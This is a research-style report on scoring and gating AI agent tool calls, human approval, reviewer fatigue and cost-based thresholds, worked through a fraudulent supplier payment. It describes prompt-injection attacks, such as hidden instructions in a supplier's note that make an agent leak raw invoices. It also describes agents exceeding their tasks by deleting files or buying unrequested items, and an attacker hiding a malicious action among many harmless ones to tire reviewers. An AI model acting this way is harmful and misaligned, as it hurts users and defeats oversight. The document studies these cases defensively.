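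The score for the call starts with the user's request and the call's input values, and rises if the request sounds destructive or the inputs are sensitive. The scorer then adds evidence from the task so far: whether earlier tool results came from trustworthy sources, whether risk has built up over several steps, and whether untrusted content is flowing into a sensitive action. The default settings multiply this contextual part by 0.25, and the contextual part can raise the score substantially only if the tool fits the user's request. That condition could be a weakness when an attacker makes the agent do something unrelated to its task, such as making a payment when the user asked only for a summary of invoices.

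A final step rescales both scores and combines them, by default with a weight of 0.55 for the tool and 0.45 for the call.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on SIA-Bench, a set of 3,000 tool calls that they built by rewriting and varying fewer original cases. Each call has a label of allow, escalate or block, which they converted to 0, 0.5 or 1. They created the target for the scorer by blending this value with a second number, based on factors such as the type of attack and the tool's permissions, to separate calls with the same label. They do not interpret the second number as the probability that an attack succeeds, and the calibration error in their tests measures agreement with the target, not with how often harm occurred.

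Two tests covered 450 calls each. One used types of cases that also appeared in the training data. The other used only prompt injections planted in content the agent reads, a type of attack absent from the training data. For each test, the table gives the number of high-risk calls among the 45 highest-scoring calls (calculated from the published precision figures) and the calibration error.

| Test | Measure | Tool's score | Call's score | Combined score |
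|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | High-risk calls in the top 45 | about 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Familiar cases | Calibration error | 0.149 | 0.216 | 0.277 |
| New type of attack | High-risk calls in the top 45 | about 4 | 24 | 25 |
| New type of attack | Calibration error | 0.298 | 0.289 | 0.298 |

On familiar cases, examining the individual call barely helped. A random choice of 45 calls would have contained about 8 high-risk ones. Against the new type of attack, the call's score was much more useful than the tool's, which found fewer high-risk calls than the 16 expected from a random choice. An open-source scanner, the strongest of the methods that examine only the tool, placed about 19 high-risk calls in the top 45. Context therefore seems most valuable when an attacker misuses an ordinary tool, as with the forged email about a supplier's bank details.

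None of the three scores was well calibrated. An error of 0.277 means that, after grouping, scores missed the target by more than a quarter of the scale on average. A low calibration error does not by itself make a gate protective. Another setting of the same system reduced the error on familiar cases to 0.081 and ranked the calls about as well, but with the thresholds chosen alongside it, its recall for malicious calls was only 2.5%.

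### The components of a score

Surapani and colleagues propose five components for a score that a system calculates before a tool call runs. For the supplier payment they would include the following:

- **Action risk** depends on the type of operation. Transferring money is riskier than reading an invoice.
- **Resource risk** depends on what the action touches, in this case a financial account.
- **Context risk** rises if untrusted content influenced the action. The new account number came from an email that nobody had verified.
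- **Delegation risk** concerns the route by which authority reached the agent. It would rise if another agent had passed on the task without its original limits, or if the permission had expired.
- **Behavioural risk** rises when the sequence, volume, destination or inputs of the agent's actions depart from its usual pattern. The supplier is familiar, but the account is a new destination.

If a user gave the agent the task directly, only context and behaviour distinguish this payment from last month's payment to the same supplier. A scorer that used only the action type and the resource would give both payments the same score. Surapani and colleagues give no formula or weights for combining the components and regard calibration as the main open question.

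Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do give a formula. They divide an action's risk into dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and score each dimension from 0 to 1 in every context that matters to it. A language model can assign the scores and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The total, called gamma, is

γ = Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c|d</sub> s<sub>c,d</sub>

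where s is the score for dimension d in context c, p is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u is the weight of the dimension. Dividing gamma by the sum of the u weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. In other words, the score is a weighted average. In a sample set of bands, the system approves actions below 30, applies various safeguards from 30 to 60 and escalates actions above 60.

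In the worked example, an agent tries to submit a sign-up form with a user's personal data to an untrusted website. Consent scores 0.80, autonomy 0.72 and reversibility 0.55, and the overall score is 58. The agent therefore has to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity before it submits the form. The example shows how the calculation works but gives no error rates.

### The supplier payment scored by two methods

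To calculate the expected loss, the company needs to know how often such payments are fraudulent. Suppose its past cases suggest that 2% of payments to newly changed accounts go to fraudsters, compared with 0.01% of payments to accounts it has used before. If the company recovers nothing, the $10,000 payment has an expected loss of 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, while the same payment to the old account has an expected loss of $1.

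For an AURA score, suppose the company uses the five dimensions from Satta Chiris and Mishra's example, with equal weights and one context for each. The scores below are invented:

| Dimension | Changed account | Old account |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversibility | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cascading impact | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Overall score** | **42** | **32** |

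Both payments fall in the middle band, although one has 200 times the expected loss of the other. When a score averages five equally weighted dimensions, any one of them can change the total by at most 20 points. The payment amount affects the total only if whoever assigns the scores takes it into account.

An average can hide a serious problem in one dimension, so Satta Chiris and Mishra include an optional measure of how concentrated the risk is, from 0 to 100. It comes to about 59 for the changed account and 60 for the old one, because reversibility dominates in both cases. The company could use it to see that each payment has one severe feature, but not to tell which payment is more likely to be fraudulent.

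Different weights would help. If consent and reversibility each counted five times as much as the other dimensions, the changed account would score 62 and go to a person, while the old account would score 43. The company would need a reason to choose those weights, ideally a record of which payments had proved fraudulent. With enough such records, it could estimate the probability of fraud directly.

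The expected loss depends just as heavily on its inputs. If the true fraud rate for changed accounts is 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected loss falls from $200 to $20. But the company can check a fraud rate against its payments, while nothing that happens later can show that 0.6 was the correct score for consent.

### Labels such as "high"

Many systems convert a score into a label before anyone sees it. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested how much the labels depend on the scoring formula. They score whole agents before deployment, not single actions, using six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, the persistence of its memory, and weaknesses in its governance, such as missing approval gates.

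They scored 13 open-source agents with this formula and with a second one that used penalties and different weights. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Each formula gave an agent one of five labels, and the labels matched for only 6 of the 13 agents (46%).

The formulas therefore ranked the agents fairly similarly but gave most of them different labels. With so few agents, the correlation is imprecise, and a larger sample could plausibly give anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. Even close agreement would not show that either formula was accurate, because the same researchers designed both and compared neither with actual incidents. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and to notice changes, not to certify that an agent is safe.

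A policy of escalating "high-risk" actions for human approval means little until the company specifies the formula for the risk score and the cut-off for "high". Changing the formula could send different payments to the clerk even if the policy's wording stayed the same. Two products that both label a payment "medium" may also have measured different things.

### Agents that know the risk and act anyway

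A company might be tempted to ask the agent for the score, since it already has all the information about the task. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that an agent's answer to a question about risk is a poor guide to what it will do. They built 328 test cases from simulated tasks in which agents had taken risky actions, and used each case in three ways:

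- In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the situation and the action, and had to recognise that the action was risky. Every model succeeded in more than 98% of cases.
- In the identification test, the model read the full record of the task, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' results. Success rates fell to between 60% and 88%.
- In the execution test, the model took over the task just before the risky action and chose the next step itself. It acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

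In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. A model could recognise this as risky when reading a description of it and still do the same thing when carrying out the task.

Every test case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed both the knowledge test and the identification test. The execution results show that a model can know about a risk and still take it. They do not estimate how often agents act dangerously in ordinary use, because the cases came from tasks in which agents had already gone wrong and another language model judged whether each new action was safe.

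Agents acted more safely when Tang and colleagues separated the judgement of risk from the task. One step rewrote the situation as a short description, and a second copy of the same model then examined each proposed action and criticised risky ones. This check raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o acted safely from 9% to 72%, while safety instructions in the agent's own prompt raised it to 54%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, still acted unsafely in more than half of the cases with the separate check.

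The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may act on their knowledge more often. Current Claude models resist prompt injection well, but the agent that deleted the files did so without being attacked. A separate judge also makes mistakes, as DeepSeek-V3 did in Chen and colleagues' tests. The case for a separate scorer is strong, but its scores need as much testing as the agent's behaviour.

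### Many small payments

Fifty payments of $200 to one account put as much money at risk as a single payment of $10,000. If the account has a 2% chance of belonging to a fraudster, each small payment has an expected loss of $4 and the large one has an expected loss of $200. A gate that escalated any payment with an expected loss above $50 would hold the $10,000 payment and run all fifty small ones. A points scale would have the same weakness, because each $200 payment would get a low severity rating. Averaging the fifty scores would not help, because the average stays the same however many payments the agent makes.

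Adding up the expected losses solves the problem. The fifty payments have a combined expected loss of $200, the same as the single payment. This total is the same whether or not the payments are connected, although the pattern of losses differs. If all fifty go to one account, the company has a 2% chance of losing the whole $10,000. If they go to fifty unrelated accounts, each with a 2% chance of fraud, the company has a 64% chance of losing at least $200 but almost no chance of losing everything.

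The gate also needs a rule for which payments to add together. A total for each task would miss a fraudster who spread the payments over several tasks, and a total for each supplier would miss one who used several suppliers' names. *NEXUS* uses the total estimated cost of a plan as a feature, but this could catch fifty payments only if the agent proposed them in one plan. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the scores of an agent's steps into one score for the sequence and updates its monitoring after each retrieval or tool call. If the score or a separate alarm crosses its limit, the system can stop, search again, use a safer tool or escalate to a person. Surapani and colleagues still count aggregation bounds, which limit what many individually permitted actions can do together, among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

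### Steps that are harmful only in sequence

Adding scores works for the fifty payments because each carries a small part of the risk. It fails when the risk comes from how steps combine. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A company may allow each action, but together they can leak the file. If each step scores 0.01 on its own, the total is 0.02, no matter how likely the email is to contain the file.

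The supplier payment can follow the same pattern. The agent receives the email about the new bank details and updates the supplier's record in the accounts system. This step moves no money, and the company can reverse it. The agent then pays $10,000 to the account on file. A scorer that examines only the payment finds a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount. The changed account number should have stopped the payment, but it now matches the company's records.

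To catch this, the scorer needs a record of where the account number came from. One signal in Zhang and colleagues' method tracks whether untrusted content reaches sensitive actions such as running code or sending messages. For the payment, the accounts system would have to label the account number as coming from an unverified email and pass that label to the gate. If the label were lost when the agent saved the new details, the payment would get the same low score as any other payment to a known account.

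The company can also score the update by its effect on later payments. A change to a supplier's bank details affects every later payment to that supplier, so its expected loss should include them all. If the supplier receives $10,000 a month and the company would take three months to notice the fraud, a 2% chance that the new details are false gives the update an expected loss of $600, three times that of the first payment. The gate would then hold the update, and the clerk could phone the supplier before the new account number entered the company's records.

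## What human approval adds

Human approval adds little protection when people click through many requests while doing other work. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. People did much better in smaller experiments where reviewing was their main task. None of these experiments tested a phone call to the supplier, which is the check that would best protect the $10,000 payment.

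### What makes a review effective

A review is effective if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reject an action, and sometimes does reject one. For the supplier payment, the clerk has to see that the account number changed and know that this can be a sign of fraud. The clerk also needs time to phone the supplier, and permission to hold up the payment even if the supplier complains that it is late. A clerk who has approved thousands of payments without a single rejection may have seen only legitimate ones, or may have stopped checking.

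According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewers must also want to do the job well and be rewarded for doing so. An accounts department that judges its clerks only by how quickly they pay invoices, for example, gives them a reason to approve.

The reviewer detection rate is the share of harmful actions sent to human reviewers that the reviewers reject. In the earlier example, the scorer sent 9 fraudulent payments to the reviewers, who rejected 6, or 67%. At a detection rate of 13.6%, they would have rejected about one, and about nine of the original ten frauds would have gone through. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so a company also needs to know what share of harmless actions its reviewers reject.

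### A test with 1,053 people

For the test, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also assessed the same commands.

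Testers rejected 143 commands, including only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers approved. The other two figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

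A good scorer achieves little if the gate, instead of denying risky actions, escalates them to people who approve almost everything. If the classifier in the table had passed its 937 suspicious commands to these testers for a final decision, they would have stopped only 137. Reviewers who received a few requests a day, each with a warning, might do better than these testers, who saw the dangerous command in a stream of ordinary ones.

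Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. It also does not explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no data or projects of their own at stake, and paid participants may care more about finishing than about the safety of an artificial workspace. The study covered only coding, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each stopped during the study. The gap is so wide that these weaknesses probably do not reverse the result for programmers approving commands, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how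 often an accounts clerk would notice a fraudulent change of bank details.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. The company reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

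Anthropic compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live service, such as deleting rows from its database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode had harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

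These percentages do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because the sample contains only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because their work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the 1,053-person test, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

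### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. Fatigue builds up with the number of requests, but automation bias can affect the first one. A clerk may approve a $10,000 payment because it is the eightieth request of the day, or because the agent has matched invoices correctly for months.

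*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Across the studies reviewed, professional experience was the most important protection, but experts still followed bad advice.

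Three of the reviewed studies found no general tendency to follow the machine. Their participants accepted advice that agreed with what they already believed and doubted the rest. This could be just as harmful for payments, since a clerk who knows and likes a supplier may be quick to believe that its new bank details are genuine. The review covers advice, such as diagnoses and hiring recommendations. A clerk approving an agent's payment faces a similar temptation to agree, but may have less information about the case than a radiologist looking at a scan.

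People also have trouble noticing when an agent works against them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents under simulated attack, and fewer than one in ten noticed. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive than other participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that, over time, reviewers can also lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work, long before any failure is visible.

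### Experiments on approving agents' actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

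One group approved or rejected every action, and approved 40.3% of those that went too far. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a language model had escalated, which included all 7 that went too far. This group still approved 46.1% of those 7.

The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan cannot say why this rate was higher, partly because these participants saw only the actions that fell under their own "ask" rules. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, although the third stopped the fewest excessive actions.

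An action can go beyond a request without being harmful. In the first group, 88% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call. Excluding that action, the group's detection rate would have been about 68%. Participants had no real money or private messages at stake.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so a reviewer can spot the violation only by connecting the attachment to earlier steps.

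Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people assigned to each screen. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact inputs. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them differently. It stated the combined effect that the action and the earlier steps would have, and linked that statement to the supporting events.

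| Screen | Malicious actions rejected | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs added | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked evidence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the gain from rearranging them was uncertain. After adjustment for the tasks and participants, the last screen reduced approvals of malicious actions by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With each of the last two screens, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

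The detection rates in these two experiments are several times higher than in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that participants knew their job was to judge the agent, while Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding work. Bad requests were also common, making up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and more than a third in Yan's first group. People who see a bad request every minute or two have reason to stay alert. A clerk may see one fraud among thousands of payments, so a detection rate of 76% is probably too optimistic for an accounts department.

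### The case for automatic checks

Those who want automatic checks to replace most approvals can cite the 800 commands that the classifier stopped and people approved. Fatigue does not make a classifier less accurate after fifty requests, and its developers can test it and correct its faults, which is much easier than retraining thousands of tired users would be. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases, Anthropic gave the classifier more context and cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%.

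A classifier can also be worth using even if it is worse than a careful reviewer, because many users don't review carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For these users, frequent requests led to less protection than a classifier would have given.

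Automatic checks can also leave most legitimate work unaffected. Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their linked-evidence screen as a gate with no human reviewer. The software tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. With an agent based on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, the gate reduced the number of attacks that led to a harmful action from 52 in 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without the gate. But it completed only 77% of the harmless tasks when the software had information about only part of what the agent had done and blocked everything it could not verify.

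Human approval may also give false reassurance. Yan's participants felt in control while approving actions that nobody had requested, and a company with a human approver may likewise feel safe enough to give its agent wider powers. If the approver stops only one bad action in seven, the company would be safer with no approver and an agent with narrower powers.

### The case for keeping human approval

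One reason to require human approval for actions with serious consequences is that the classifier misses some dangerous commands. It allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. That error rate may be acceptable for commands whose effects a programmer can undo, but not for large payments. An attacker who finds a request that passes the classifier can also reuse it, perhaps against every company with the same software.

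A person can get facts that the software doesn't have. If the email is a convincing forgery, the classifier and a clerk at a screen may both miss it, but a phone call to the real supplier will expose it. The 1,053 testers had no equivalent way to check a command with an outside source.

Actions with serious consequences are rare enough for a person to investigate each one. Nobody can investigate every command a programming agent runs, but a clerk could spend ten minutes on each change of bank account. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which software decides the clear cases and sends people the ones for which it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

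Users of auto mode already keep some decisions for themselves, in line with Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally. The cloud engineer in Vorwerck's account weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake would be. A manager at another company, Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These choices show what experienced users consider too serious to delegate, but not how many mistakes their reviews catch.

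The evidence favours automatic checks for a programming agent's routine commands. The argument for human approval of a payment to a changed account is convincing, but it depends on the phone call being made, and no measured detection rate supports it. A clerk who only glances at the screen should not count as the same safeguard. People who decided from the prompt alone caught one in twenty of the commands that the classifier missed.

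### What may improve review

Sending people fewer requests is the most common proposal. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every bad action up to a limit of, say, 25 requests. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. An attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The reviewer approves the malicious action 40% of the time if the system sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, but catches it if the system sends only 26%.

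The simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue, but Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic found a detection rate of 17% early in a session. If that figure applied, avoiding fatigue would raise detection from 5% to 17%, and most dangerous actions would still get through. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests instead of 18 were no better at rejecting the bad ones, though a session of about eleven minutes may be too short to tire anyone. Reviewing fewer requests saves time, but only weak evidence suggests that it makes people notice much more.

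The evidence for giving approvers better information is stronger, because Hossain and colleagues measured its effect on actual decisions. For the supplier payment, the screen could show that the account number came from an email on Tuesday and that nobody has confirmed it, with a link to the email. A general explanation from the agent of why the payment is correct could make decisions worse, since Romeo and Conti found that explanations often increase people's trust in wrong advice.

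Active checking helps more reliably. In a study of personnel selection in the same review, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people who examined an AI system's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. They checked more when told that the system could make mistakes, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced reliance on wrong suggestions by making people think for themselves, for instance by deciding before they saw the suggestion, although participants liked these methods less. An accounts system could apply the same idea by requiring the clerk to enter the account number that the supplier read out over the phone, which the software would compare with the number in the payment.

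Reviewing a whole plan lets people correct the agent's approach before it starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among several alternatives to simply approving or rejecting an action. Another lets the reviewer change a proposed action, so the clerk could restore the old account number instead of rejecting the payment. There is little evidence that plan review catches more harm. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but that may be because they want a different design, and Anthropic did not test how many dangerous plans they approve.

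A plan may also leave out an important detail. "Pay this week's 40 invoices" would look fine to a clerk even if one account number had changed. The agent can depart from the plan as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when the agent changes its plan. A company that approves payments in a batch would therefore still need to check each account number against the approved list.

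A second approver could in theory improve detection substantially. If two reviewers each caught 70% of frauds and erred independently, together they would catch 91%. If each caught 13.6%, together they would catch only about 25%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they see the same screen and the second may rely on the first. The classifier and the testers missed many of the same commands even though neither saw the other's decision. The experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues all measured individual decisions, so they provide no estimate of the benefit of a second approver. A company that uses two approvers should at least have the second decide before seeing the first one's answer. Neither approver should gain from the payment going through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this separation of roles for oversight in general.

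The same work suggests planting known errors among the agent's proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. A missed error can prompt a break, a change of reviewer or more training. An accounts department could occasionally insert a fake payment to a changed account, with the bank connection disabled for that request, and count how often the clerk stopped it. If the clerk stopped 15 of 20 fake payments, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but with so small a test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

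## How thresholds are set

A well-placed threshold is the probability of harm at which two ways of handling an action cost the company the same on average. For the $10,000 payment, with reasonable inputs, the threshold for asking a careful clerk is below 0.1%, and the threshold for denying the payment outright is near 4%. If the clerk approves almost everything, hardly any payments are worth reviewing. In practice, thresholds are often set without such a calculation. For example, the code change that introduced Codex's reviewer included no explanation for its cut-off of 80.

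### The expected cost of each disposition

Six quantities determine the costs:

- **p**: the probability that the action is harmful, which has to be a calibrated probability and not an index of points.
- **L**: the loss if a harmful action runs.
- **c**: the cost of one review.
- **d**: the reviewer detection rate.
- **f**: the chance that a reviewer wrongly rejects a harmless action.
- **B**: the cost of stopping a harmless action, such as a late fee and an annoyed supplier.

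| Disposition | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | L | pL |
| Escalate | c + fB | c + (1 − d)L | c + (1 − p)fB + p(1 − d)L |
| Deny | B | 0 | (1 − p)B |

Every review costs c. The reviewer also stops a harmless action with probability f and misses a harmful one with probability 1 − d. Running an action and flagging it costs the same as only running it, minus whatever the company recovers because somebody reads the flag in time.

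Escalation is cheaper than running when

c + (1 − p)fB + p(1 − d)L < pL

Collecting the terms that contain p gives c + fB < p(dL + fB), so the gate should escalate rather than run when

p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB)

The numerator is the average cost of reviewing a harmless action, made up of the reviewer's time and the occasional mistaken rejection.

The denial cut-off comes from comparing the last two rows of the table. Denial is cheaper than escalation when

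(1 − p)B < c + (1 − p)fB + p(1 − d)L

which rearranges to

p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − d)L + (1 − f)B)

Between the two cut-offs, escalation is the cheapest disposition.

### The thresholds for a $10,000 payment

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $10,000, c is $5 (ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour), f is 0.02 and B is $50. One column uses a detection rate of 0.9, which a careful clerk who phones suppliers might achieve. The other uses 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers rejected dangerous commands.

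| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate above | 6 / 9,001 = 0.067% | 6 / 1,361 = 0.44% |
| Deny above | 44 / 1,049 = 4.2% | 44 / 8,689 = 0.51% |

The gate should escalate a payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent if the careful clerk would review it, but should run the payment without review if the reviewer would be the inattentive clerk, because that review would cost more than it saved.

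The earlier estimate for payments to newly changed accounts was a 2% chance of fraud. At that probability, running the payment has an expected cost of $200 and denying it costs $49. Escalating it costs $26 with the careful clerk and $179 with the inattentive one. The company should therefore escalate the payment to a careful clerk, but deny it if only an inattentive one is available. A payment to the old account, with a 0.01% chance of fraud, should run whichever clerk is available.

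The denial cut-off is very sensitive to how often the reviewer misses a bad payment. A perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0) would raise it to 90%, since there would be little reason to deny a payment outright when a $5 review could show whether it should go through.

### When no review is worth its cost

If reviewers are bad enough, the escalation cut-off rises above the denial cut-off and no probability of harm justifies a review. Escalation can be the cheapest option only if

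d − f > c/B + c/L

The left side measures how much more often the reviewer rejects harmful actions than harmless ones. A reviewer who rejected both equally often would add nothing, whatever the rate. In the payment example the right side is about 0.10, so d must exceed 0.12, and the rate of 0.136 is only slightly above that.

Below that level, the company would do better to set a single cut-off at B/(L + B), or about 0.5%, and run every action under it and deny every action over it. A company that cannot accept so many denials has to improve the review or reduce the possible loss, for example by limiting how much the agent can pay to a new account.

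Detection rates published for other tasks also give a narrower band than the careful clerk's rates. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best screen rejected 75.8% of malicious actions and 14.2% of harmless ones. With those rates and the same costs, the gate should escalate payments with a 0.16% to 1.5% chance of fraud. A payment with a 2% chance would fall just above the band, mainly because the reviewers would miss about a quarter of the frauds. Phoning the supplier should raise the detection rate considerably.

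### Choosing the inputs

The gate has the amount of each payment, so it can vary the probability cut-off by amount. With the careful clerk, the cut-off for escalation is 3.3% for a $200 payment and 0.0067% for a $100,000 payment. Both correspond to an expected loss of a little under $7, so escalating any payment with an expected loss above $7 would work for all sizes. The equivalent figure for the inattentive clerk is about $44.

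The company can often choose a disposition without knowing p precisely. For changed accounts, fraud rates of 0.2% and 2% lead to the same disposition because both lie between the careful clerk's two cut-offs. More data on fraud would be useful only when the estimate is near a cut-off.

The cost of stopping an honest payment, B, is harder to estimate. It might be $500 instead of $50 if a late payment led the supplier to hold back a delivery. The careful clerk's denial cut-off would rise from 4.2% to 33%, while the escalation cut-off would rise only from 0.067% to 0.17%. The company should know who chose B, because that person decided how much fraud it will risk to keep its suppliers happy.

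McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, and language model charges at 20 to 25%. These figures are not a general estimate for AI agents, because they cover only this use and McKinsey gives no sample or method for them. They also leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure. For an agent that opens accounts for bank customers, McKinsey would expect experts to review 10 to 20% of runs.

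If those shares are right and oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would save 35 to 37.5% of variable costs, more than would be saved if the language model were free. This gives managers a strong reason to raise the escalation threshold. They would see the saving every month, but the additional fraud may not appear for years.

Automatic reviews cost far less. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer that costs about $0.019 a task, with a median delay of 3.2 seconds. It runs a programming agent's command in a sandbox and examines a short report of what changed before deciding whether to approve the command. In one case, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool, which also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, but the reviewer blocked it because the report showed the overwritten file.

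If an automatic reviewer with c = $0.019 matched the careful clerk's d and f, the escalation cut-off would fall from 0.067% to 0.011%. Nearly all of the remaining cost would come from wrongly rejected payments, so reducing c further would hardly lower the cut-off. However, a sandbox can only show what a command does to a computer. It could show that the payment tool would send $10,000 to the new account, but not who owns that account.

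### Chow's reject option and Elkan's cost matrix

The calculation combines two older results. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify difficult cases. He derived the best rule for declining and showed how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for a wrong answer that costs 1 and a rejection that costs c. The system should reject a case when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − c. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, it should reject whenever p is between c and 1 − c. The payment formulas give the same two cut-offs if L and B are both 1 and the reviewer is perfect. Chow's rule therefore includes a fixed cost for the hand-over but no term for the reviewer's mistakes. Those mistakes account for most of the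 difference between the two columns in the payment example.

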